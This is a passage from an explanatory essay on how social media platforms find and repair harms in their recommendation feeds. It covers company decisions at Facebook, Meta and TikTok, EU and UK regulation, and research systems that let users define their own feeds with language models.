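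Both BuzzFeed and the parties had an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own choices. But they described much the same pressure despite working in different fields and countries, and Facebook's own researchers thought the parties' complaint worth recording. The accounts can't show how much more negative the parties became, or how much of that change would have happened anyway.

Adaptation isn't always harmful. A publisher who writes more informative headlines to escape a clickbait demotion is doing what the platform wanted. The harm arises when the measure differs from the concept it stands for, so one remedy is to use a measure that matches the concept more closely. A rater or language model that reads a discussion can distinguish a quarrel from a conversation, which a count of comments can't do. X's rule against posts that fish for replies instead keeps the measure and only limits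 who can benefit from it.

These remedies don't last, because authors learn what a classifier misses. A company can keep the details secret, as X does with much of its detection, but then honest authors can't tell what they did wrong.

Companies can also adapt to a measure. Isola observes that TikTok's evidence about its user controls covers how many people adopt them, not what they achieve. If regulators accepted that as proof of safety, a platform could satisfy them by promoting a button that hardly works. New York's attorney general alleges that TikTok tested a refresh button that didn't work. Biometric Update reports that the company allegedly placed users in groups with a non-working version more than 63,000 times across three experiments in 2023. If so, a count of people who refreshed their feeds could have included everyone who pressed that version. The attorney general also alleges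 that the working version ignored a user's history for only 200 videos. TikTok broadly denies the allegations and disputes the state's description of the feature.

### Is the cycle still slow?

In 2021, Stray and colleagues called the repair cycle "fundamentally reactive". Companies dealt with one problem at a time, often when it was already widespread, and user research, metrics, datasets and training took "months if not years". Language models have since made some of this work much faster. Pinterest now gets labels within a day, and tens of thousands of labels can cost less than $30. At Kuaishou, Yang and colleagues measured the savings for an entire round of repairs:

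| Stage | Before | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting 500 cases | 7 days | 50 minutes, plus one day of a reviewer's time |
| Analysing 500 bad cases | 2 days | 90 minutes, plus one day of a reviewer's time |
| Updating a rule | 2 weeks | 3 hours, plus one day of a reviewer's time |
| Whole round | 2–3 weeks | 3–5 days |

The repairs also improved over time, with the first update fixing 49.2% of the bad cases it targeted and the tenth fixing 83.1%. The system uses a record of earlier attempts to plan new ones.

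"Months if not years" doesn't describe the small repairs that Kuaishou's agents make, which took only two to three weeks even before the agents were introduced. The agents can only adjust existing rules, for example by changing how similar two products must be before the system treats them as repetitive, or by correcting the catalogue. They can't write new code or change the ranking model, and a person reviews each change before it goes to an A/B test.

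Larger repairs gain less from faster labelling because it is only one part of the work. Suppose a company needs 6 weeks to research a harm, 4 to agree on a definition, 6 to collect labels, 2 to train a classifier, and 8 for A/B tests and review, for a total of 26 weeks. If language models produce the labels in a day, the repair still takes about 20 weeks. Models may also help with the research and drafting, but they can't shorten a test of whether people feel better after a month.

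A company can also change its ranking too quickly. Facebook assembled the first version of its MSI formula in just over a month at the end of 2017, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. Someone at the company asked in an internal note how it could use rigorous research to choose the weights in so little time. Facebook says it did significant research and tested several versions before launch. Correcting the formula took much longer than creating it. Facebook launched it in January 2018 and reduced the emoji weights in September 2020, more than two and a half years later.

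Automation helps companies handle several problems at once. A tool such as AURA sorts failures into many categories, and different teams can work on different ones. But separate repairs can interfere with each other. Suppose three teams build demotions for videos about body image, self-harm and medical advice, and each demotion multiplies a video's score by 0.7. A video in which a doctor talks about recovering from an eating disorder may trigger all three and keep only 34% of its score, although no team intended such a large penalty. Companies therefore need to test the repairs together as well as separately.

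Faster tools are a weaker answer to the criticism that the cycle is reactive. They can help engineers find a failure sooner after it appears and test a proposed change on past traffic before launch. But late discovery wasn't the main difficulty in the two best-documented cases here. TikTok described the danger of clustered videos in 2021, and Facebook's staff warned about controversial posts early on. Even with quicker labels, TikTok would still have had to decide how much repetition to allow, and Facebook how much engagement to give up for a calmer feed.

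## Who decides whether a repair is made

The team that builds a repair usually needs other people's approval to launch it. If an A/B test shows that users see less harmful content but open the app less often, the staff responsible for growth and the team whose product loses traffic may object. When the teams can't agree, executives decide.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiment

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), published in The New York Times that November, gave outsiders a rare view of such a negotiation by describing internal Facebook documents. Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people, which alarmed some employees. A Facebook team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad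 for the world, and demoted those posts in the News Feed.

Facebook's later question about Reels asks whether a video matches the viewer's own interests, whereas this survey could detect when someone enjoys a post but thinks it does harm. Its wording is ambiguous, though, because a user might call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world, or say the same of anything a political opponent posts.

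In early tests, the demotion made objectionable posts less visible, but it also reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook, which executives watched closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in an internal summary. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but neither sessions nor time spent fell, and Facebook approved it.

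In a hypothetical example, bad posts get 10% of views. A strong demotion targets posts that account for half of those views and cuts their views by 80%, which leaves 6%. A weak demotion targets posts that account for four-fifths of the bad views and cuts their views by 30%, which leaves 7.6%. If the strong demotion reduces sessions by 0.3% and the weak one doesn't reduce them, a company that picks the weak one values those sessions more than a further cut of 1.6 percentage points in bad views. If the company allows no drop in sessions, sessions become a guardrail metric, and it must reject any demotion that lowers them, however much harm the demotion would prevent.

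Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over decisions. His reply doesn't contradict the summary, because a fall in sessions can be one reason among several. The team gave that fall as the reason for trying again.

Some objections were unrelated to engagement. Facebook employees had built a classifier for "hate bait", posts that break no rule but provoke many hateful comments. Two people who knew about the discussions said that the policy team restricted it to groups because on pages it would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity division, disputed this. He argued that the classifier could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that attackers could get a page demoted by posting abusive comments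 on it. These are real weaknesses in the design, but Facebook may also have been worried about the politics.

### What insiders told the BBC

In March 2026 the BBC published the accounts of more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders from Meta and TikTok. One of them, a former Meta engineer whom the BBC calls Tim, was on a team that worked on reducing "borderline" content, which is harmful but legal, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. Tim said that a senior vice-president decided to stop limiting borderline posts that users were engaging with, because Meta was losing ground to TikTok. "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down," he said.

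According to Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, safety staff who wanted to introduce a protective feature on Reels, Instagram's short videos, needed the agreement of the teams that ran Reels. Motyl said those teams had a reason to refuse, because toxic material gets more engagement.

Motyl also gave the BBC an internal research paper on hostile comments. According to the paper, bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than in comments on main Instagram feed posts, hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement were 7% more prevalent. These are relative differences, so if bullying made up 0.10% of comments on feed posts, it would make up 0.175% of comments on Reels.

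The paper compared Reels with another part of Instagram, rather than Reels before and after a decision, so it can't establish that missing safeguards caused the difference. Reels may reach more strangers, who may be ruder than friends. The paper also doesn't test Tim's claim, because it counted comments that broke Meta's rules and he was talking about posts that didn't. His claim is supported only by his own account.

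TikTok divided the work in a way that could let harm grow without anyone deciding that it should. Ruofan Ding, who helped build the recommender from 2020 to 2024, said that the engineers paid little attention to a video's content. "To us, all the content is just an ID," he said. They relied on safety teams to remove harmful posts. As TikTok changed its algorithm almost weekly, Ding began to see more borderline videos, which appeared only after users had browsed for a while.

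A member of TikTok's trust and safety team, whom the BBC calls Nick, showed reporters the dashboard where the team received its cases. A case in which someone had compared a politician to a chicken had a higher priority than one in which a 16-year-old in Iraq had complained of sexualised images that purported to show her. Nick said that staff had asked to put young people first and that managers refused. He believed that the company wanted to stay on good terms with politicians to avoid regulation.

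Both companies deny the accounts. Meta said it doesn't deliberately amplify harmful content to make money. TikTok spoke of "fabricated claims" and said dedicated teams handle child safety cases in parallel with Nick's team. Nick's dashboard can't show how those teams rank their work, but it did contain complaints from teenagers.

### Meta's reversal in January 2025

A company that makes a repair is also free to withdraw it. After the 2020 US election, Facebook gave more weight to a score for the quality of publishers' journalism, which made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, but Rosen said that Facebook had never planned to make the change permanent.

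In January 2025, Meta went much further, ending its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and narrowing its automated enforcement. According to Fortune (2025), the automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Meta would rely on users to report less severe violations, including bullying, before it acted.

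Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* pointed to two sentences near the end of Meta's announcement. In them, Meta wrote that it had demoted too much content that its systems predicted might break the rules, and that it was ending most of these demotions and would require greater confidence for the rest. Meta also stopped demoting misinformation in the United States.

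Meta's main argument was about posts it had wrongly restricted. In December 2024 it removed millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of these may have been removed by mistake, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Even at one million removals a day, that would be 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes. The digital rights group EFF (2025) agreed that automated flagging had caused many errors and pointed to reports that Meta had heavily restricted LGBTQ+ content.

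Arturo Béjar, who had found that reports on Instagram rarely led to a removal, told reporters that the reliance on user reports worried him more than the end of fact-checking. A system that relies on reports also misses what upset people who block an account or close the app without reporting anything.

### Errors and prevalence since the change

Meta says it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a drop of more than 75% on a weekly basis. The company had turned off inaccurate systems, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several reviews before a removal.

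But a company can make fewer mistakes just by removing fewer posts. Suppose it removes 1,000,000 posts and 15% of the removals are wrong. That is 150,000 mistakes. If it then removes only 500,000 posts with the same error rate, it makes 75,000 mistakes.

Precision doesn't have this problem. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the middle of 2026. The comparison is rough because these figures are global and the 75% is for the United States, but it suggests that Meta's removals became more accurate and that much of the fall in mistakes came from removing less. Precision also doesn't measure recall, which may have fallen.

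Prevalence is a better guide to what users see, and Meta reports that it stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, though not for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
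| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The share in 2026 is about three times what it was before the change, but the reversal can't be blamed for all of the increase. Reviewers began to label posts differently in 2025, so the earlier and later figures aren't comparable. The figures may become incomparable again, because Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. The clearest evidence that the reversal had a downside is the first rise, which Meta partly attributes to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. Meta has tightened enforcement again in other areas. Nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, after Meta used language models to find posts it had been missing.

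These figures also leave out any hateful posts that Meta's rules have allowed since the company relaxed them in January 2025.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) argues that the effect on politicians was severe. In June 2026 it published an analysis of nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before the change and the six months after. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. KSL's *Violent threats against lawmakers surged after Meta eased content moderation, report finds* reports that all abusive comments rose from roughly 24,000 to roughly 78,000.

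These figures are counts of abusive comments, not shares of all comments, so part of the rise could come from people commenting more. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because the share of abusive comments would have stayed the same only if about 1.9 million of the 8 million comments dated from before the change and 6.1 million from after it. CCDH classified the comments with a language model that was about 79% accurate, but the model's errors would create a false increase only if they differed between the two periods.

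A bigger problem is that the change came two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, and a new government may have made people angrier at Congress whatever Meta did. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the two causes. CCDH's result is still compatible with Meta's steady prevalence figures, since an extra 54,000 comments would barely change a figure based on all views on Facebook.

### What EU law requires of the cycle

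In the United States, Meta could make these decisions largely on its own. In the EU, it must also comply with the Digital Services Act. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks that arise from how their services are built and used (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining systemic risk*), and then to reduce them. These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

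Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to look for risks in several broad areas, including illegal content, elections, fundamental rights, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. It must do this at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires the platform to respond with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as testing and adapting its recommender. Outside auditors check the platform's work. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that companies publish the assessments and audits towards the end of each year, in documents that are long, legalistic and hard to understand.

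If Facebook ran its "bad for the world" experiment in the EU today, the version it rejected could count against it, because the results would suggest that a more effective measure was available. Facebook might have to explain why the weaker one was enough. A company could respond by running fewer such tests, but failing to look for problems is also risky. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

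The law doesn't set the weight of a penalty or the highest acceptable prevalence. It requires a "proportionate" response, which leaves the company to propose a balance that the Commission can then challenge. Freedom of expression is among the rights at stake, so a platform that wrongly restricts many posts also creates a risk that it has to assess.

### Ofcom's codes for children's feeds

British rules are narrower but more specific. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom issued codes on protecting children, which took effect in July 2025. They apply to the feeds of platforms where children face a medium or high risk of seeing the content the codes cover.

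Such a platform should keep content out of children's feeds if it is likely to be pornography or to promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It should at least give a low rank to content that is likely to be violent, hateful or bullying, or to encourage dangerous stunts. It should do the same with posts that stigmatise body types or promote hopelessness, which would include some of what Meta's researchers called "eating disorder adjacent". The largest platforms should also let children say that they don't want to see something. A company may use other methods if it can show that they protect children as the act requires.

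The codes cover content that is "likely" to be harmful, so a platform can't wait for a moderator to confirm each case and may have to act on a classifier's estimate. The company still builds the classifier and chooses the threshold. It also needs to know which users are children, so the protection depends on how well its age checks work.

| Step | Digital Services Act | Ofcom's children's codes |
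|---|---|---|
| Identification | The company looks for risks in broad areas set by law | The law and Ofcom name the kinds of content |
| Operationalisation | Mostly up to the company, which needs evidence for its claims | Ofcom gives examples, and the company builds the detection |
| Adjustment | The company chooses measures that must be effective | Keep the content out of children's feeds or rank it low |

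The British approach gives a growth team less room to bargain over the result, but it covers only harms that lawmakers and Ofcom have already named. The European approach can address a new harm sooner if the company looks for it or the Commission notices that the company hasn't.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The largest European fines for breaking these risk duties have gone to online shops. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for underestimating the risk of illegal and unsafe products, including how its recommender contributed to that risk. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that X's earlier €120 million fine was for transparency failures, not for breaking these duties. Temu called its own fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and not its current systems.

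The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in July for failures in both assessment and mitigation. According to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*, the Commission found that AliExpress's recommender was promoting illegal products and that the company hadn't checked whether it had enough moderators. It also objected that the company had relied on a single metric, which didn't measure whether illegal listings were appearing or coming back in a modified form. Under the law, a company may therefore also have to defend how it measures a harm.

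Cases about social network feeds are less advanced. The Commission has issued preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design and rabbit holes but hadn't fined the company over either by early November, as Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026) reports. The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram. In July it preliminarily found that both platforms also had an addictive design, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026).

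Another preliminary finding, of 3 December, shows how a company can keep identifying a problem without repairing it. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta named scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four yearly assessments, and that the Commission says the risk stayed largely the same throughout. Meta rejects the finding and says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before a user reported them. But removals can rise because scammers post more ads, and the total doesn't measure how many people still saw one. The Commission says scam ads have had billions of views in the EU.

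Meta has already agreed to change something less contentious, which is how users report illegal content and appeal against decisions, which can include demotions. The Commission made Meta's promises binding on 30 November, and the company has four months to comply. Reporting must take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and people who appeal will be able to explain why and attach evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Easier reporting matters more now that Meta waits for reports before acting on many violations.

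Ofcom issued its first fines under Britain's Online Safety Act in late 2025. It fined sites for lacking age checks and for ignoring its requests for information, not for what a feed had recommended.

American pressure has come mainly from lawsuits and state laws. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a case in which most US states accused it of designing addictive features for children and hiding its research on the harm. California has barred platforms from giving users under 16 access to potentially addictive features. Google, Meta and TikTok sued the state over that law in November, according to Engadget.

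## Letting users and other outsiders define what to detect

Regulators can require a company to look for harms, but its staff still write most of the definitions. Stray and colleagues, who wanted users and other affected people to take part in that work, proposed four directions for research in 2021:

- Better measures. Governments already assess well-being by combining how people say they feel, what they say they have done, and statistics such as the unemployment rate. Companies could borrow these measures and agree on standard tests for each field, such as news or music.
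- Participation. The people a recommender affects would help to design it, have more control over how it runs, and have a good way to raise new problems. Some of them never use it, such as the residents of a quiet street that a navigation app fills with traffic.
- Interactive learning of values. The recommender would learn what people care about through a continuing exchange with them. Search engines cause fewer of these problems because people type in what they want, whereas autoplay and endless feeds give them little chance to do so.
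- Reflective judgement. A service might show someone a summary of the past month's recommendations and ask how well they matched that person's goals. Many people say they watch more television than they approve of in retrospect, so the answers could differ a good deal from their clicks.

### A food charity that let people vote

Stray and colleagues illustrate participation with a system that Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe in *WeBuildAI* (2019). 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect donated food and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries, and it has to choose among hundreds of possible recipients. A nearby pantry saves the volunteer driving time, but one farther away may need the food more.

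A few dozen employees, volunteers, and representatives of donors and recipients set the balance, rather than the charity's staff alone, according to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). Each person's preferences went into a model that could rank the recipients on that person's behalf. *WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs.

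The models then vote on each donation by the Borda rule, which awards points by rank. Suppose there are three pantries, and a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Pantry A is the closest, B is a little farther away in a much poorer area, and C is the farthest. Three models that give the most weight to short drives rank them A, B, C. Two that give the most weight to need rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so the food goes to B, although three of the five models ranked A first. The rule favours an option that most models rank fairly high over one that some rank last.

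*WeBuildAI* reports that the new algorithm distributed food better and that participants considered the process fairer. The work also revealed inconsistencies in how people at the charity, 412 Food Rescue, had been making decisions. But the charity had one kind of decision to make and could identify the groups it affected. A social network would have to do the same for millions of people who want different things from it.

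### Describing a feed in plain words

Individuals can also now define categories that matter only to them, because a language model can apply a category from a written description alone.

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Their system works in four stages:

1. A language model turns the user's description into a list of sources and a list of things to include or limit. The user can edit both.
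2. The system collects recent posts from those sources and checks for new ones every 30 minutes.
3. A language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's instructions. Posts that score 0 are filtered out.
4. The system orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity. It uses a weighted Borda count, in which the user chooses how much each criterion matters.

Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds, 15 of which included instructions to reduce or remove something. For example, one participant followed researchers who also posted about politics. Bonsai let the participant see the research posts without the political ones, whereas blocking the researchers would have removed both.

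Annotators checked posts for 14 of the feeds. They judged 70% relevant and 16% irrelevant, and found that the system should have excluded another 7%. The check didn't measure recall. All but one of the participants were academics, who may be unusually willing to write instructions.

Some users found it hard to say what they wanted. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a major obstacle to custom feeds. One person in their study asked for sports scores and news and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. In answer to a language model's question about which leagues mattered, the person named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

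The model interviews the user about the purpose of the feed, then its topics, and finally qualities such as tone. To build the feed, a language model first removes irrelevant posts and then rates the rest. The researchers separated these steps because, with a single prompt, the model sometimes gave high ratings to posts that met the user's other wishes but were on forbidden topics.

In the experiment, 400 people each described a feed by hand. Half then went through the interview, and the other half wrote a second description using written guidance on what to consider. Everyone compared the two resulting feeds without being told which was which.

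| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in their first feeds. Written guidance made no significant difference, so the benefit seems to have come from the questions and examples. The gain is modest, and some participants may have guessed which feed they had worked harder on. The interview could also make a feed too narrow. Some people found theirs repetitive, and one who had asked for *Star Wars* posts got fewer of them because the extra requirements diluted the main one. Having at most 20,000 posts to choose from made this problem worse.

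### Refining a category while watching

Both systems require people to stop and describe a feed, and what they want may change afterwards. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension that asks for corrections while people watch YouTube Shorts. A user creates a preference, such as "see more" science facts or "avoid" video games. The extension can also suggest one, for instance after the user dislikes a video.

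YouTube loads upcoming videos in advance, which gives Compass time to examine them. A language model describes each video from its title, other text and three still images. Compass converts this description and the user's preference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar they are. If the similarity is above a threshold, the video counts as a match. If it is near the threshold, Compass asks the user whether the video belongs in the category, and uses the answer to refine the category. This is a form of active learning in which the user is the rater.

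Compass removes videos that match an "avoid" preference. If fewer than 6% of recent videos match a "see more" preference, it searches for suitable ones, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's recommender will suggest more. It can also insert videos directly.

Barua and colleagues compared Compass with a version that had no prompts and adjusted the feed only when a user created a preference or pressed a button. Eight people used Compass and seven used the simpler version, for up to five half-hour sessions over 10 days.

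| | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of videos that users wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on them | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to a preference, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of simulated viewing, per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |

Part of the difference follows from the design, since Compass itself inserted 107 matching videos. The groups did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw. The gap in wanted content also narrowed over the sessions, although Compass stayed ahead. The study had only 15 participants, recruited through personal connections, so the result is suggestive at best. The strongest finding is that people rarely changed their preferences without a prompt, with the seven users of the simpler version making one change between them.

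### Ranking by personal values

People can also choose among categories that someone else has defined. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) used 19 personal values, such as caring, achievement and tradition, from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model scores how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system adds up the weighted scores.

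Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A post that praises a nurse might score 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, for a total of 4. A post about the author's own promotion might score 0 and 6, for a total of −3. The calculation works like an ordinary value formula, but its inputs are scores for what a post expresses instead of predictions of what the user will do.

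The language model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while individual raters differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. In the first experiment, in March 2025, 141 X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then compared pairs of feeds made from their own For You posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised feeds ranked by caring 90% of the time, but did no better than chance when the value was avoiding upsetting other people.

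In July, another 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their feed 72.6% of the time when they changed one slider, and 61.5% when they changed several. Among people who could move all the sliders, the new order had almost no correlation with X's. These results show that people can often see the effect of their choices, but the experiments didn't test whether they would prefer such a feed after a month.

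The system could only reorder posts that X had already selected, but order alone can affect which posts people choose. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found that moving a post in a simulated Reddit feed from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being chosen by about 40%. Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choices.

### When people get what they say they want

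All these systems are built on the assumption that feeds improve when they are ranked by what people say they want instead of what they click. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested that assumption with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants judged each tweet and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

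Twitter's ranking selected angrier and more partisan tweets than the chronological timeline did, with more hostility towards the other political side. People felt worse about that side after reading them. They liked the ranking's tweets slightly better overall, but its political tweets significantly less. The ranking therefore showed people political tweets they said they didn't want, even though Twitter's own tests had found that it kept them on the site longer.

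The researchers then simulated a third ranking. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, −1 if not, and 0 if the person was indifferent, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

Most of the improvement, however, came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, similar posts made people colder towards the other party. In Milli's study, the new ranking did not significantly change how people felt about either side, compared with Twitter's ranking.

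A small change to the simulation avoided much of this problem. When tweets had the same score, the researchers put those without political hostility first instead of choosing at random. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores, so this rule can affect many positions in the feed. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. But users hadn't asked for the rule. The researchers added it because they had decided that hostility was harmful.

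The simulation used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking. A platform with a larger pool might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. Like an A/B test, the simulation also couldn't show how authors would adapt.

### Who performs which step

These methods still identify a category, detect it and adjust the feed. The main change is in who does the first step.

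| | Who defines the category | Detection | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonsai | The user | A language model scores each post | Filtering and ranking |
| Feed elicitation | The user, with suggestions from a language model | A language model checks relevance and quality | Filtering and ranking |
| Compass | The user, with suggestions from the software | The software compares descriptions of the video and the preference | Removing and inserting videos, and simulated viewing |
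| Ranking by personal values | Psychologists define the values, and the user sets the weights | A language model scores 19 values | Ranking |

A user can now complete a round of repair in minutes, which partly answers the objection that companies fix only the problems their designers notice. For example, one Bonsai user in Britain wanted a timeline with no mention of the United States, a request that an American company is unlikely to prioritize.

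Users don't identify problems entirely on their own, however. In the feed interviews, people often repeated or even copied the language model's suggestions. Some may have recognised what they already wanted, while others may have accepted whatever sounded reasonable. Suggestions that include avoiding "sensational claims" but never mention body image will influence which problems people think of.

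The language model also handles much of the second step, classification. If someone asks for less "outrage", the model has to classify an angry report about a real injustice as outrage or not. The user can notice an unwanted post that gets through, but not a good one the system removes. Companies can estimate such errors by labelling a sample, but few people would do that for their own feed. A personal repair also has no A/B test or guardrail metric to show whether it left the user better off.

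Reflective judgement could change the process more, because users can rate a month of recommendations without anyone having to name what was wrong with them. Facebook's survey model already works without a named fault, though its surveys cover single videos. But a system that learns from such ratings still needs labels, a model that predicts them and a change to the ranking, so the methods tried so far keep most of the repair cycle.

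These systems also need a platform that cooperates or that outsiders can work around. Bonsai depends on Bluesky's openness, and Compass depends on how YouTube currently loads its videos. El Malki and colleagues doubt that a large platform could afford to run a language model on every post for every user, and expect cheaper models to do most of the processing. They note that Threads and Instagram have announced finer control over topics, and that Elon Musk has promised that X users will be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok. They also warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company offers controls that few people use and barely changes its ranking.

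### Will people use the controls?

Many users may not use tools that let them define what to detect. Barua and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of users build their own feed on platforms that allow it. One participant who had the simpler version of their system forgot it existed. Users also rarely use platforms' own buttons, such as TikTok's "Not interested".

The Bonsai participants had volunteered to build feeds, yet only four of the 15 put in significant effort and found it worthwhile. Five made few changes after the first version. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and gave up on it or built another. One participant wanted more control but also wanted "to continue to be lazy".

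Compass shows that well-timed questions can get people to give more input, at least over ten days when they are paid $80. Over a year, people might start dismissing the same questions as they do other notifications. Most people will probably keep the default feed, so a company that offers custom feeds still needs to repair the default one.

### Wishes that harm the user or others

A system that follows instructions faithfully will also follow harmful ones. If a teenager preoccupied with weight loss asks Compass for more videos on extreme dieting, it will search for them, play them in the background and add them to the feed. Popowski and colleagues worry that people might shut out all news, or choose only "candy" and no "vegetables".

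Some people feel uneasy about writing down what they want from a feed. One Bonsai user thought that every feed creates an echo chamber but that "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". Another wanted to see less about a war or similar conflict for their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people couldn't escape it.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can change their feeds, for example by letting them raise or lower the prevalence of a value only within the range common among all users. Nobody could then filter out an opposing value completely. The system could also select posts that express opposing values but that people on different sides appreciate. Either measure could reduce isolation, but someone other than the user would have to set the limit or choose the posts.

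Letting users filter their own feeds does even less to protect other people. If 5% of users filter out a video promoting a false cancer cure, and they would otherwise have seen it as often as everyone else, its views fall by only 5%. Those users were probably also the least likely to believe it. The target of a hateful video can remove it from their own feed, but others can still watch it.

Custom feeds can also create new harms. Popowski and colleagues warn that someone could publish a feed that collects posts by members of a vulnerable group, and so direct harassers to people who expected only a small audience. Compass registers likes that no person gave, and if millions of people used it, those likes could distort what YouTube recommends to everyone else.

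Such harms call for a shared decision, like the food charity's vote. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes similar voting for AI systems built from models that many people contribute. Each model would rank the options, and the Borda rule could combine the rankings. Votes could also be weighted by how much each model contributes, though a similar rule on a social network might favour the most active users over the people they harm. The researchers haven't put such voting into practice and ran their test systems centrally. To use it for a feed, a platform would first have to decide who gets a vote, including which people who never open the app.
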